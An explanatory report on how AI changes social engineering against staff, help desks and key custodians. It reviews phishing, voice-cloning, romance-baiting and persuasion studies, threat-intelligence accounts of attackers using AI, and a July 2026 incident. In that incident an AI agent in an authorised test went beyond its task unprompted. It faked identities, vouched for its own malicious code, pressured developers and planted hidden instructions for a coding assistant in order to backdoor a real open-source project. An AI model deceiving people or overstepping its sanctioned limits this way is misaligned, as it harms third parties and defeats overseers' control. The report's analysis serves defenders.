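Developers treat insiders as one of the hardest threats. When Anthropic introduced its protections in May 2025, it revised its policy so that the required level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Employees can't train and run models without some access to the systems that process the weights.

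A few insiders are impostors from their first day. Crowell & Moring describes North Koreans who pose as IT professionals, sometimes using deepfakes, to get remote jobs at American companies. The US Department of Justice has said that such workers used their access to steal money and data or to extort their employers. The impostor deceives whoever makes the hiring decision, and the company then issues the impostor genuine credentials, so even phishing-resistant authentication will accept every login.

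New York's financial regulator recommends video checks during hiring, but deepfakes can weaken them. Crowell & Moring advises companies to keep verifying identity throughout a person's employment and to treat outside contributors with the same caution, however long they have been contributing. At xz Utils, Tan used more than two years of contributions to build trust before adding the backdoor.

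## Experiments on deception by AI

The approaches to Drift and xz Utils took months or years of human effort, and even a short call to a help desk needs somebody who can improvise. AI could change this in three ways, which commentators often treat as one. It could deceive better than a skilled person, deceive about as well for less money, or reach far more people, however often it succeeds with each. An attacker who needs one particular key custodian has to deceive that person well, but one who could use any of 5,000 employees can make up for poor deception by trying many of them.

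Researchers have tested AI-written email most thoroughly. They have done much less testing of AI telephone calls, which are the main danger to help desks. In all the experiments below, the researchers gave the AI its task, so the results don't show whether AI agents deceive people unprompted.

### Written messages

In 2023, people still wrote better phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 with emails written by people. Among 112 participants, click rates reached 44% for the AI's emails and 79% for emails by people who used psychological techniques, according to a summary by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026).

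A year later, AI and human experts appeared to be equally effective at phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, offered them a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group received ordinary spam, edited until it passed email filters, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email. In one of these groups, the researchers could correct the email before sending it. The AI's uncorrected emails and the experts' email both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for the spam. Human corrections raised the AI's rate only to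 56%.

This tie is weak evidence of equal skill. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for the AI and the experts could differ by up to 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored one to each person, and the experts might have done better if they had tailored theirs too. The trial is better evidence that the AI can do the research as well as the writing. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the participants and inaccurate for only 4%.

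The team later published the trial in a journal as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). The click rates come from the same 101 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Both also report a test of AI as a defence, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter a nuisance in a busy office.

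*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a much larger test, on about 9,000 university staff, of phishing emails that imitate messages from inside the organisation. Overall, AI-written and human-written emails did about equally well at getting people to open the email, click the link and enter data on the linked page. Measuring data entry is useful because clicking a link doesn't by itself reveal a password. But as Czybik and colleagues point out, trials like this one used fixed templates, so they compared how well AI and people write a single message for everyone.

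Czybik and colleagues tested personalised emails on a similar scale, in a phishing exercise among the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. A web search for the employees' email addresses found public information about 4,010 employees. AI used this information to write individual emails to 3,310 people. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100, chosen at random, and had the same information and seven minutes for each email. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by people and one by AI.

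| Type of email | Volunteers who clicked (Heiding and colleagues) | Staff who clicked (Czybik and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, not written by AI | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, corrected by people | 56% | not tested |
| Written by human experts | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |

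In Braunschweig, the expert's emails had 2.4 times the click rate of the AI's. Only 99 of the expert's emails arrived, but even the low end of the margin of error for their click rate, about 17%, is well above the AI's rate. However, one expert wrote all of them, and the researchers used modest, openly available models that they ran on their own computers. They regard the AI's result as a lower bound on what AI can do. A leading model of late 2026 might narrow or close the gap.

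Personalisation probably raised the click rate by less than the near-tripling, from 3.9% to 10.0%, that Czybik and colleagues report. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the web search had found nothing, and these employees clicked on generic emails less often than colleagues with public information did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who had public information. About 7% of them clicked on the AI's version and 5% on the human one. The click rate for personalised emails was roughly one and a half to two times the rate in this more similar group.

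More public information didn't make the AI's emails more effective. Employees with the fullest profiles clicked about half as often as other recipients of personalised emails, possibly because they were more careful to begin with. Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the public information that can be found from an email address. Based on their figures, shortening a long profile would probably achieve little, though attackers can't send this kind of email to an employee if a search finds nothing about them. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, also advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage in advance.

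Results from volunteers don't carry over to a workplace, and the table also shows why. More than half of Heiding's volunteers clicked on an AI-written email, but only a tenth of the Braunschweig staff did. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails from strangers. The staff had received a warning and training material a week before the exercise, with instructions to delete suspicious emails. The two trials also used different AI models, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

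*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) studied personalisation in phishing emails without deceiving anyone. The researchers recruited 180 American workers, who supplied details about their jobs and knew they would be judging simulated phishing. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote emails for each worker at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace alone up to a colleague and a shared project. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, and the average rating for how convincing the emails were rose from 57 to 64 out of 100.

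What people say they would do in a survey is a poor guide to whether they would click a real link. AI also wrote every email, so the survey can't show whether a person would have written more convincing ones. The results on reporting may be more useful to employers, because security teams rely on employees to report suspicious emails. When people chose not to open the link, they said they would report the email 37% of the time at the lowest level of personal detail and 28% at the highest. Across all responses, the share who said they would report it fell from about 25% to 16%. Fewer reports would add to an existing problem, since individually written emails already make it harder to find others from the same attack. But personal details sometimes made people more wary. A third of participants' comments about them were negative, often because the AI had got something about the job wrong.

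### Voices on the telephone

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether people notice that a caller's voice is synthetic. Twenty-two participants listened to 16 clips of the opening seconds of scam calls. Two American men had recorded half of the clips, and speech software had produced the other half from the same scripts. Participants identified the source correctly 37.5% of the time, less than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

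Listeners who heard no difference between the voices should have scored close to 50%, so a score of 37.5% suggests that they did hear one and attributed it to the wrong source. Yet the researchers' separate measure of how well listeners could tell the voices apart was near zero. The small number of voices may explain this, since the test used only two human readers and two synthetic voices. A person reading out scripted hesitations may well sound less natural than good software. The results support the more cautious conclusion that these listeners couldn't reliably pick out the AI and were often confident when they were wrong. Bhatti and colleagues also cite a review of 56 studies that found people unreliable at detecting deepfakes in general.

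The software used generic voices, so the test doesn't show how well people recognise a clone of somebody they know. A generic voice may be enough to fool a contracted help-desk worker who has never met the caller. The test also didn't measure whether people would comply with a caller's request. A worker who can't tell a synthetic voice from a human one can still insist on proof of identity, and one who notices the difference may comply anyway.

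An earlier experiment more closely resembled a help desk. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that combines a language model with speech software and a telephone connection. Participants played employees who handled outside calls for a company, and the researchers gave them both public and sensitive information about it. Participants took three calls, each from a different AI caller, without knowing that the callers were automated. The researchers ran the experiment in four waves to test whether knowing more about the study made people less willing to disclose information. Bhatti and colleagues, who review the experiment, describe the rate of disclosure as substantial.

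An automated caller could hold a conversation well enough to obtain information it shouldn't have had. But AI made all the calls, so there is no way to tell whether a human caller would have done better. The participants didn't work for the company whose secrets they were guarding, so they had less reason than real staff to be careful, but they also had no queue of impatient callers to hurry them. The callers wanted information, while a caller to a help desk often wants a worker to change an account.

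### A week of conversation

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether AI can build trust over seven days. They studied romance-baiting, in which criminals build a relationship with a victim by text message before steering them towards a fake investment. The researchers told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that wrote its messages mainly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made small typing errors, delayed its replies and had instructions to deny being an AI.

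The AI and human partners kept the conversations platonic, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished the week, 46% installed the app at the AI's request and 18% at the human's. The volunteers also rated the AI significantly higher on trust and sent it most of their messages.

Those percentages represent ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Because the same volunteers dealt with both partners, the comparison depends on how many complied with one and refused the other. If everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people complied with the AI alone, and chance would produce a gap like that about 3% of the time. With any less overlap, the difference would not be statistically significant on an exact test. The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons,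 so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's suggestion.

The human partners were university members who took part as one of their regular duties, not skilled deceivers. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger motives. In the earlier telephone experiment by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 40% of employees complied after a single call from a person. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the earlier one makes 46% compliance after a week of friendly conversation look less remarkable.

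More impressively, the AI kept up its false identity for a week. Some volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see warning signs as obvious once the truth is known. Hindsight bias could explain why the signs felt obvious, but not why so many people chose correctly, since guessing would have produced about 11 right answers. The volunteers had evidently noticed real differences without drawing the right conclusion, so a specific warning might have helped them.

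Automatic filters may be of little use against this kind of deception, because a friendly conversation contains nothing they are designed to block. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The tools flagged some conversations, but always for irrelevant reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment.

### Persuading people in text

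The largest comparison of AI with skilled people concerns persuasion, not deception. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid online participants in four experiments. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data so that they couldn't switch to the most favourable analysis without readers being able to tell.

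In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British public policy. They then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI, without being told which, that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

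| Human persuaders | Number | Change produced by people | AI's further advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each earlier conversation had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching didn't improve their results significantly, and no individual persuader's estimated effect in the first two experiments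 exceeded the AI's average.

The advantage seems to come from the quantity of text. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds.

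False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. This is probably the result most relevant to deception.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

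Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When donors from the fourth experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the donors gave.

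### From an opinion to a credential

Someone who agrees slightly more with a policy after a conversation has not handed anything over. A help-desk worker makes a yes-or-no decision about whether a caller is a particular employee, usually under a rule about what counts as proof. Argument can't establish the caller's identity, and a worker with a good procedure doesn't have to weigh it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

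The donation experiment comes closer to a security mistake, because people gave up real money. But they risked at most £1, the charity was genuine and no rule required them to refuse. Installing an unfamiliar app at a new acquaintance's suggestion is closer still, though Gressel's volunteers had no employer whose policy they might break. Staff who bypass a check may lose their jobs, which gives them a reason for caution that none of these participants had.

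Persuasion fades over time, but that does little to protect an operator. A voter has months to reconsider before an election, whereas a password reset takes effect within minutes, so a worker who has doubts the next morning is too late to prevent it.

AI may also be less effective on the telephone than results from text suggest. A caller who has to sound human can't speak 294 words in a second, so much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could disappear in speech. But they didn't test speech, and a voice might have its own advantages. Help desks that handle requests by chat are closer to the conditions of the experiment.

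None of these trials tested a working help desk, and published trials of one appear to be rare or non-existent, so any figure for how often AI deceives help-desk staff is a guess. A good trial would have both human and AI callers contact the same desk under its normal procedure, and count the credentials that staff gave out. Consent would be difficult because the staff couldn't know about each call in advance, and few companies would want to publish how often their desk had failed.

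### Quality, cost and scale

There is little evidence that AI deceives better than a skilled person. AI clearly out-argued experts in text about policy when it could write more and faster than they did, but that was persuasion, not deception. In the one email trial that gave an expert and an AI the same information about each recipient, the expert won easily. The AI did better in the week-long chat experiment, but its human partners were beginners, and the telephone experiments did not include skilled human callers for comparison. These findings could soon be out of date, because the trials of email, voices and long conversations used models well behind those of late 2026. Only Hackenburg and colleagues tested models released that year.

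The case that AI costs less is much stronger, at least for email. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising an email with AI at about $0.03, which comes to $0.30 per click if one in ten emails gets a click. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, an expert's seven minutes of work on an email would cost $3.50, or about $14.50 per click even at the expert's higher success rate. That is nearly fifty times as much, though the AI figure leaves out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues separately estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The AI in Braunschweig was therefore less effective than a skilled person but far cheaper, which differs from the common claim that AI does equally good work for less.

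Savings on single emails may not extend to long deceptions. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. A relationship that lasts for weeks takes many messages, and each one costs the operator money. But the cost comparison is different for criminals who have to pay ordinary wages, and Gressel and colleagues expect AI prices to keep falling.

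AI's advantage in scale is also well supported for email. The expert in Braunschweig would have needed about 386 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to write to all 3,310 people the AI contacted. If the expert's success rate had held, those emails would have produced roughly 800 clicks, compared with the AI's 330. Few attackers would spend ten weeks on the extra clicks when one compromised account may be enough.

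Scale helps an attacker less against operators because there are few of them. A company with 5,000 employees might have 20 people on its help desk and five key custodians. Repeated attempts on the same five people give them more chances to become suspicious and warn one another. Saving the cost of a human expert also matters little to a thief who hopes to empty a wallet worth millions. The quality of each attempt therefore matters most against operators, and that is where the experiments provide the weakest evidence that AI has overtaken skilled humans.

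## How attackers use AI against staff

Experiments can show what AI can do to people, but it is harder to know how attackers use it because they don't publish their results. The fullest public account comes from Google, which investigates break-ins through its Mandiant team and can see what suspicious users ask its AI model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports the findings in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which appeared on February 12, with further editions in May, September and November.

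Google describes attackers using AI to research people and write to them, to hold conversations with them, and to run the later stages of a break-in, which may no longer involve deceiving anyone. The evidence is good for research and the later stages but much weaker for conversations, especially by telephone.

### Finding the right person and writing to them

The February edition contains the clearest link between AI and an attack on particular people. A group that Google labels UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google saw both the requests and the emails, so this is strong evidence that AI helped choose the targets. It doesn't show how many recipients gave anything away, or whether an ordinary web search would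 have worked as well.

Other cases in the same edition are less direct. A Chinese group compiled details about individuals in Pakistan and soon added similar people to its targets, though Google saw no attack that followed directly from this research. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, looked up official email addresses and gave Gemini a target's biography to help invent a suitable persona. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters researched job roles and salaries at security and defence companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that this kind of research looks much like an honest recruiter's, which makes it hard for an AI model to recognise and refuse.

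Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 reports that attackers asked AI models to map the hierarchies of departments such as finance, internal security and human resources at large companies, as well as the companies' relationships with outside firms. Google warns that attackers can use such maps to write to people with administrative privileges. One attacker also tried to identify the exact model of computer a target used, and asked the AI to find photographs of the person with it.

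An outsider who wants a password reset or a change of permissions first has to identify the few employees who can grant it. That used to take hours of reading. If AI does it in minutes, a company can no longer count on its administrators being hard to find, and its procedures have to work even when the caller knows whom to ask for.

By September, SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) was reporting similar activity by other groups, including a Chinese one that used AI to profile important targets and to draft and translate messages. Most of the named examples involve governments, which could already afford researchers and translators. Criminals who write poorly in their victims' language probably gain more, because staff have long learned to treat clumsy grammar as a warning sign. The February edition makes this point too, but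 Google's examples don't show how much these criminals gain.

Attackers can also reach staff through an AI system they already trust. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal group called TeamPCP, which tampered with the descriptions of open-source software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious code to developers. The developer is allowed to install software on a computer that often holds credentials, and may never see a message from the attacker. The attack relies on the developer installing the package without checking it independently.

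### Conversations and calls

In February, Google described "rapport-building phishing", in which attackers use AI to exchange believable messages with a victim and win their trust before sending anything harmful. This would be a real-world version of the week-long chat experiment, in which an AI kept up a false identity with volunteers. But in the Iranian and North Korean cases Google gave with this description, attackers used AI for research, personas and translation. These cases don't establish that an AI held a whole conversation with a victim by itself.

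Some of the most confident statements about AI-assisted phone attacks have been forecasts. In late 2025, Google Cloud predicted that attackers would use AI more in social engineering, including voice phishing with cloned voices. Forecasts from large security companies may well come true, but people sometimes repeat them later as if they were findings.

Google's May edition describes a pro-Russian propaganda campaign whose videos imitated the voices of real journalists. Although anyone could study the recordings, Google's analysts wrote only of "suspected" voice cloning. An investigator who has only a help desk worker's memory of a call has far less evidence.

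Criminals also sell AI services to one another, but their advertisements are unreliable. Google's February edition describes a service whose sellers claimed to have built their own AI model but actually used commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. An advertisement for an AI calling service deserves the same suspicion. It shows that somebody expects criminals to pay for automated calls, but showing that the calls work would require recordings, payment records or victims whose accounts can be matched to the service.

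### Credentials taken without deceiving anyone

The strongest evidence of AI agents in real attacks comes from attacks on computers rather than on people. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 companies and had succeeded in a few cases. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, agents carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt.

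Yet in February 2026, Google wrote that it had not seen attackers using the agent capabilities that one tool advertised. The two companies may have seen different activity, since each can best observe how its own model is used. By May, Google had described a suspected Chinese group that used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of September 2026 reported an attack in which AI agents stole credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents searched for other vulnerable systems and collected credentials from them, solving technical problems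 without a person's help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's internet addresses. The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours and obtained thousands of credentials.

The agents took the credentials from machines, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they deceived anyone to get them. The news reports do not explain how the attacker got into the first organisation, so it is unclear whether an employee made a mistake at that stage. The attacker's identity is also uncertain. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE, ITPro and CyberInsider describe only a financially motivated attacker.

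CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the methods familiar but the speed and independence new. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute, too fast for staff to replace each one as it is stolen. Google also found a separate server with a system for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Anyone with such a collection can log in as somebody else without having to trick a help desk.

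Some malicious software uses the victim's own AI. Kutscher describes a program that checked infected computers for AI tools and gave them prepared prompts to search for configuration files, where programmers sometimes leave passwords and keys. The owners had installed the tools for ordinary work, and no one had to approve the search.

Google's language became stronger in the autumn. On October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered guidance on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agents designed for security testing. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 then said in its title that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* that, according to Google, attackers were using AI to study software updates, identify the flaw each one fixed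 and build an attack on it without human involvement.

Google described the overall threat as having reached "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator still involved. An agent called "autonomous" may therefore complete one difficult task alone while a person chooses the victim and decides what to do with the access. According to SiliconANGLE, as of September Google had seen no attack that was autonomous from start to finish. CyberInsider's version of that statement is narrower, covering only agents that both discover and exploit unknown flaws. Neither version rules out agents that run most of an attack, as in the case Anthropic reported.

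### Break-ins that needed no AI

Sceptics can point to many successful attacks in which AI had no obvious part. Kutscher judged that the breaches of 2025 were not the direct result of AI, and wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Mandiant had investigated hundreds of break-ins that year, so this judgement rests on more evidence than most. But it covers 2025, and the six-hour theft took place in the second quarter of 2026.

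Attacks can become faster for reasons other than AI. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which then steals data or demands a ransom. In Mandiant's figures, the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the change to closer cooperation, with the first group now often installing the second group's software during the original break-in.

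In *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (September 30, 2026), the security journalist Zack Whittaker wrote that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI, despite the marketing around it. Whittaker drew on years of reporting on such attacks, hacking groups' accounts of their methods, and published research, but accepted that AI may make it easier for less skilled people to start.

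The article lists Cisco, the internet provider Charter, the phone company RingCentral and Google among the victims of similar calls. Google, which has perhaps the best public view of AI misuse, lost data when a caller tricked an employee and gained access to a database of customer contact details. Criminals have been carrying out this kind of attack by telephone for years.

Troy Hunt, who runs the breach register Have I Been Pwned, made the same point about Odido, where a caller posing as IT staff obtained an employee's login. After the Dutch police published their reconstruction of the call, Hunt wrote that it had involved "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." The recording supports him about the voice, but it can't show whether the caller had used a chatbot beforehand to research the company or build the page. Nothing in the police account suggests that the caller did.

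Whittaker's evidence has a different weakness, because hackers who speak to journalists have reasons to present themselves as talented performers and may not mention the tools they use to prepare. Still, if AI voices were clearly better at this work, the most successful groups would probably be proud of having them.

### How both sides can be right

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told reporters in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He and Whittaker are talking about different things, although their statements seem to contradict each other.

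| Claim | Source | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attackers can be assumed to use AI in some capacity | Hultquist, in ITPro | Any use at any stage, including translation and programming |
| 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI | Kutscher | The causes of break-ins that year |
| The top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI | Whittaker | The most successful telephone callers |
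| There was no AI in the Odido attack | Hunt, in Whittaker | One call and one fake page |
| The era of autonomous attacks has arrived | Google, in Mancini | Agents that carry out several stages, with a person still involved |

In a hypothetical set of 100 break-ins, attackers used a chatbot at some point in 90, perhaps to fix a program. AI wrote the message that deceived an employee in ten, and it spoke to an employee in two. A company could truthfully say that attackers used AI in 90% of these break-ins, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that no AI spoke to anybody in 98%. Neither figure measures how many of the break-ins would have failed without AI, which is closer to what Kutscher meant by "the direct result".

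Even Google's publications differ in emphasis in this way. The foreword to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) mentions attackers using AI for "hyper-personalized social engineering", while Kutscher's announcement of the same report plays down AI as a cause. They can both be accurate, since an attacker may personalise a message with AI but get in because the company had no proper check on password resets, and the investigator will reasonably blame the missing check.

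Whittaker's view also fits the experiments. AI's clearest advantage over skilled people in them was its low cost, and practised callers after a large prize have little need to save labour. Beginners and criminals who don't speak their targets' language have more to gain. AI calling could therefore spread widely while the best-known groups carry on as before, and a journalist who follows those groups might be among the last to notice.

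### What a call leaves behind

Investigators can sometimes tell that AI helped to write a program. In May, Google reported that criminals had prepared an attack on a popular administration tool using a program that AI had probably helped to write. Google did not think they had used Gemini, so it had no record of their requests. It still had high confidence that AI was involved because it could examine the code, which had long explanatory notes, a textbook layout and an invented severity score for the flaw it exploited.

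A telephone call seldom leaves anything comparable. Many companies don't record calls to ordinary employees. Telephone lines also compress speech, which can remove some of the detail an analyst would look for and add distortions. The employee's impression is poor evidence, because listeners in laboratory tests couldn't reliably tell synthetic voices from human ones. Even a perfect recording wouldn't show that a human caller was reading an AI's suggestions from a screen.

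Companies that provide AI models may hold better evidence, because their logs can show what a customer asked for and when. But Google can't search Anthropic's logs, and neither company can see what happens on a model that an attacker runs privately. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected Chinese group had begun to run openly available models inside cloud systems it had broken into, so the providers couldn't monitor its requests. As more attackers do this, providers will find fewer cases in their logs, even if attackers' use of AI is growing.

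A computer seized by police, a confession from a member of the group, or a provider's logs matched to the time of the call could still show whether a caller used AI. Such evidence takes months to emerge, and most victims never get any. Until then, "no evidence of AI" usually means that nobody was in a position to find it. The lack of evidence doesn't make AI use likely either, because people could make convincing calls long before the technology existed.

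Victims also have a motive to suspect AI. An employee who says the caller used a perfect clone of the director's voice sounds less careless than one who believed a stranger, and a company may prefer to tell its customers that the attack was sophisticated. A journalist or analyst who repeats such an account should find out whether anyone examined a recording.

### Survey figures and the companies that publish them

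Security companies often publish surveys of how many businesses have faced AI attacks. The people who answer usually have no better evidence of AI use than the employees who took the calls, which can greatly distort the results.

Suppose 100 companies each receive one fraudulent call, and ten of the callers use a synthetic voice. If staff recognise half of the synthetic voices and wrongly suspect 20% of the human ones, the survey will count five AI calls correctly and 18 human calls by mistake. The survey result would be that 23% of companies faced an AI voice attack, when the true figure is 10%. If staff guessed at random, the result would be about 50%, even if no caller had used AI.

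A survey's wording can raise the figure further. The question "Have you experienced or suspected an AI-enabled attack?" would include a badly written email that somebody thought a chatbot wrote. A company that sells protection against deepfakes has an obvious reason to ask the broad question and put the answer in a headline. It can also choose which surveys to publish, and it may survey its own customers because they are easy to contact, though they are likely to be more worried than most people.

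Google has a commercial interest because it sells both AI models and security services, and the November announcement that autonomous attacks had arrived also promoted a Google product for defending against them. *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (Riley, 2026) reports that Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed the February edition as "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI. Kolochenko also has a commercial interest, since he runs a competing business.

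Google's specific cases are more reliable than its general statements. Google gains little from reporting that hostile governments used Gemini to choose their victims, and the same February edition stated that no state-backed group had achieved a breakthrough with AI that fundamentally changed the threat. A company trying only to frighten customers would probably have left that out. Google's general statements, such as Hultquist's assumption about all attackers, are harder to check because they don't include a count of cases.

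A more useful survey would ask companies what attackers used AI for in their most recent confirmed break-ins and what evidence the companies have, and it would include "don't know" as a standard answer. For telephone calls, "don't know" would probably be the most common answer by far, which may be why it hasn't made headlines.

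## AI agents that deceived people without being told to

In July 2026, an AI agent picked out a real person and tried to deceive them, although nobody had told it to. This happened during an authorised test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. When criminals use AI, by contrast, they choose the victims and intend the deception.

### One challenge, 122 runs

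AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges to measure how well models can attack computer systems. The agent has to find a protected piece of data, the flag, inside a small simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the July exercise compared an existing network with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

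Most of the runs went as intended, but in ten, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 of these actions between July 25 and 28.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

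Mythos 5 went outside the test in about a fifth of its runs, but those runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that agents in separate sessions also shared credentials.

Most of the 19 actions came from one run. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target machine got its software from a project on GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork, whose developer was not involved in the test.

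The developer maintained the project and could accept code from outsiders. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code under an invented identity, used a second invented identity to vouch for it, and wrote to two developers under false names to press for approval. It also planted hidden instructions meant for the developer's AI coding assistant. GitHub lets people contribute under any name, so the second account's support was no evidence that another person had looked at the code.

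The backdoor attempt lasted about 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). In the xz Utils attack, fake users also pressured a maintainer, but that deception took more than two years.

### How a student and a maintainer stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed that the code was malicious and warned the maintainer publicly. SC Media, citing an interview with Reuters, reports that Demir didn't realise the two accounts arguing back belonged to an AI agent. Both accounts insisted that the code was harmless, and Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code.

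Demir could settle the question from the code itself, without working out who owned the accounts. But the false endorsement affected his confidence, and someone with less time or skill might have yielded to the apparent majority. Demir also had no formal duty to check anything, and a project that attracts fewer curious strangers would have had only its maintainer to rely on.

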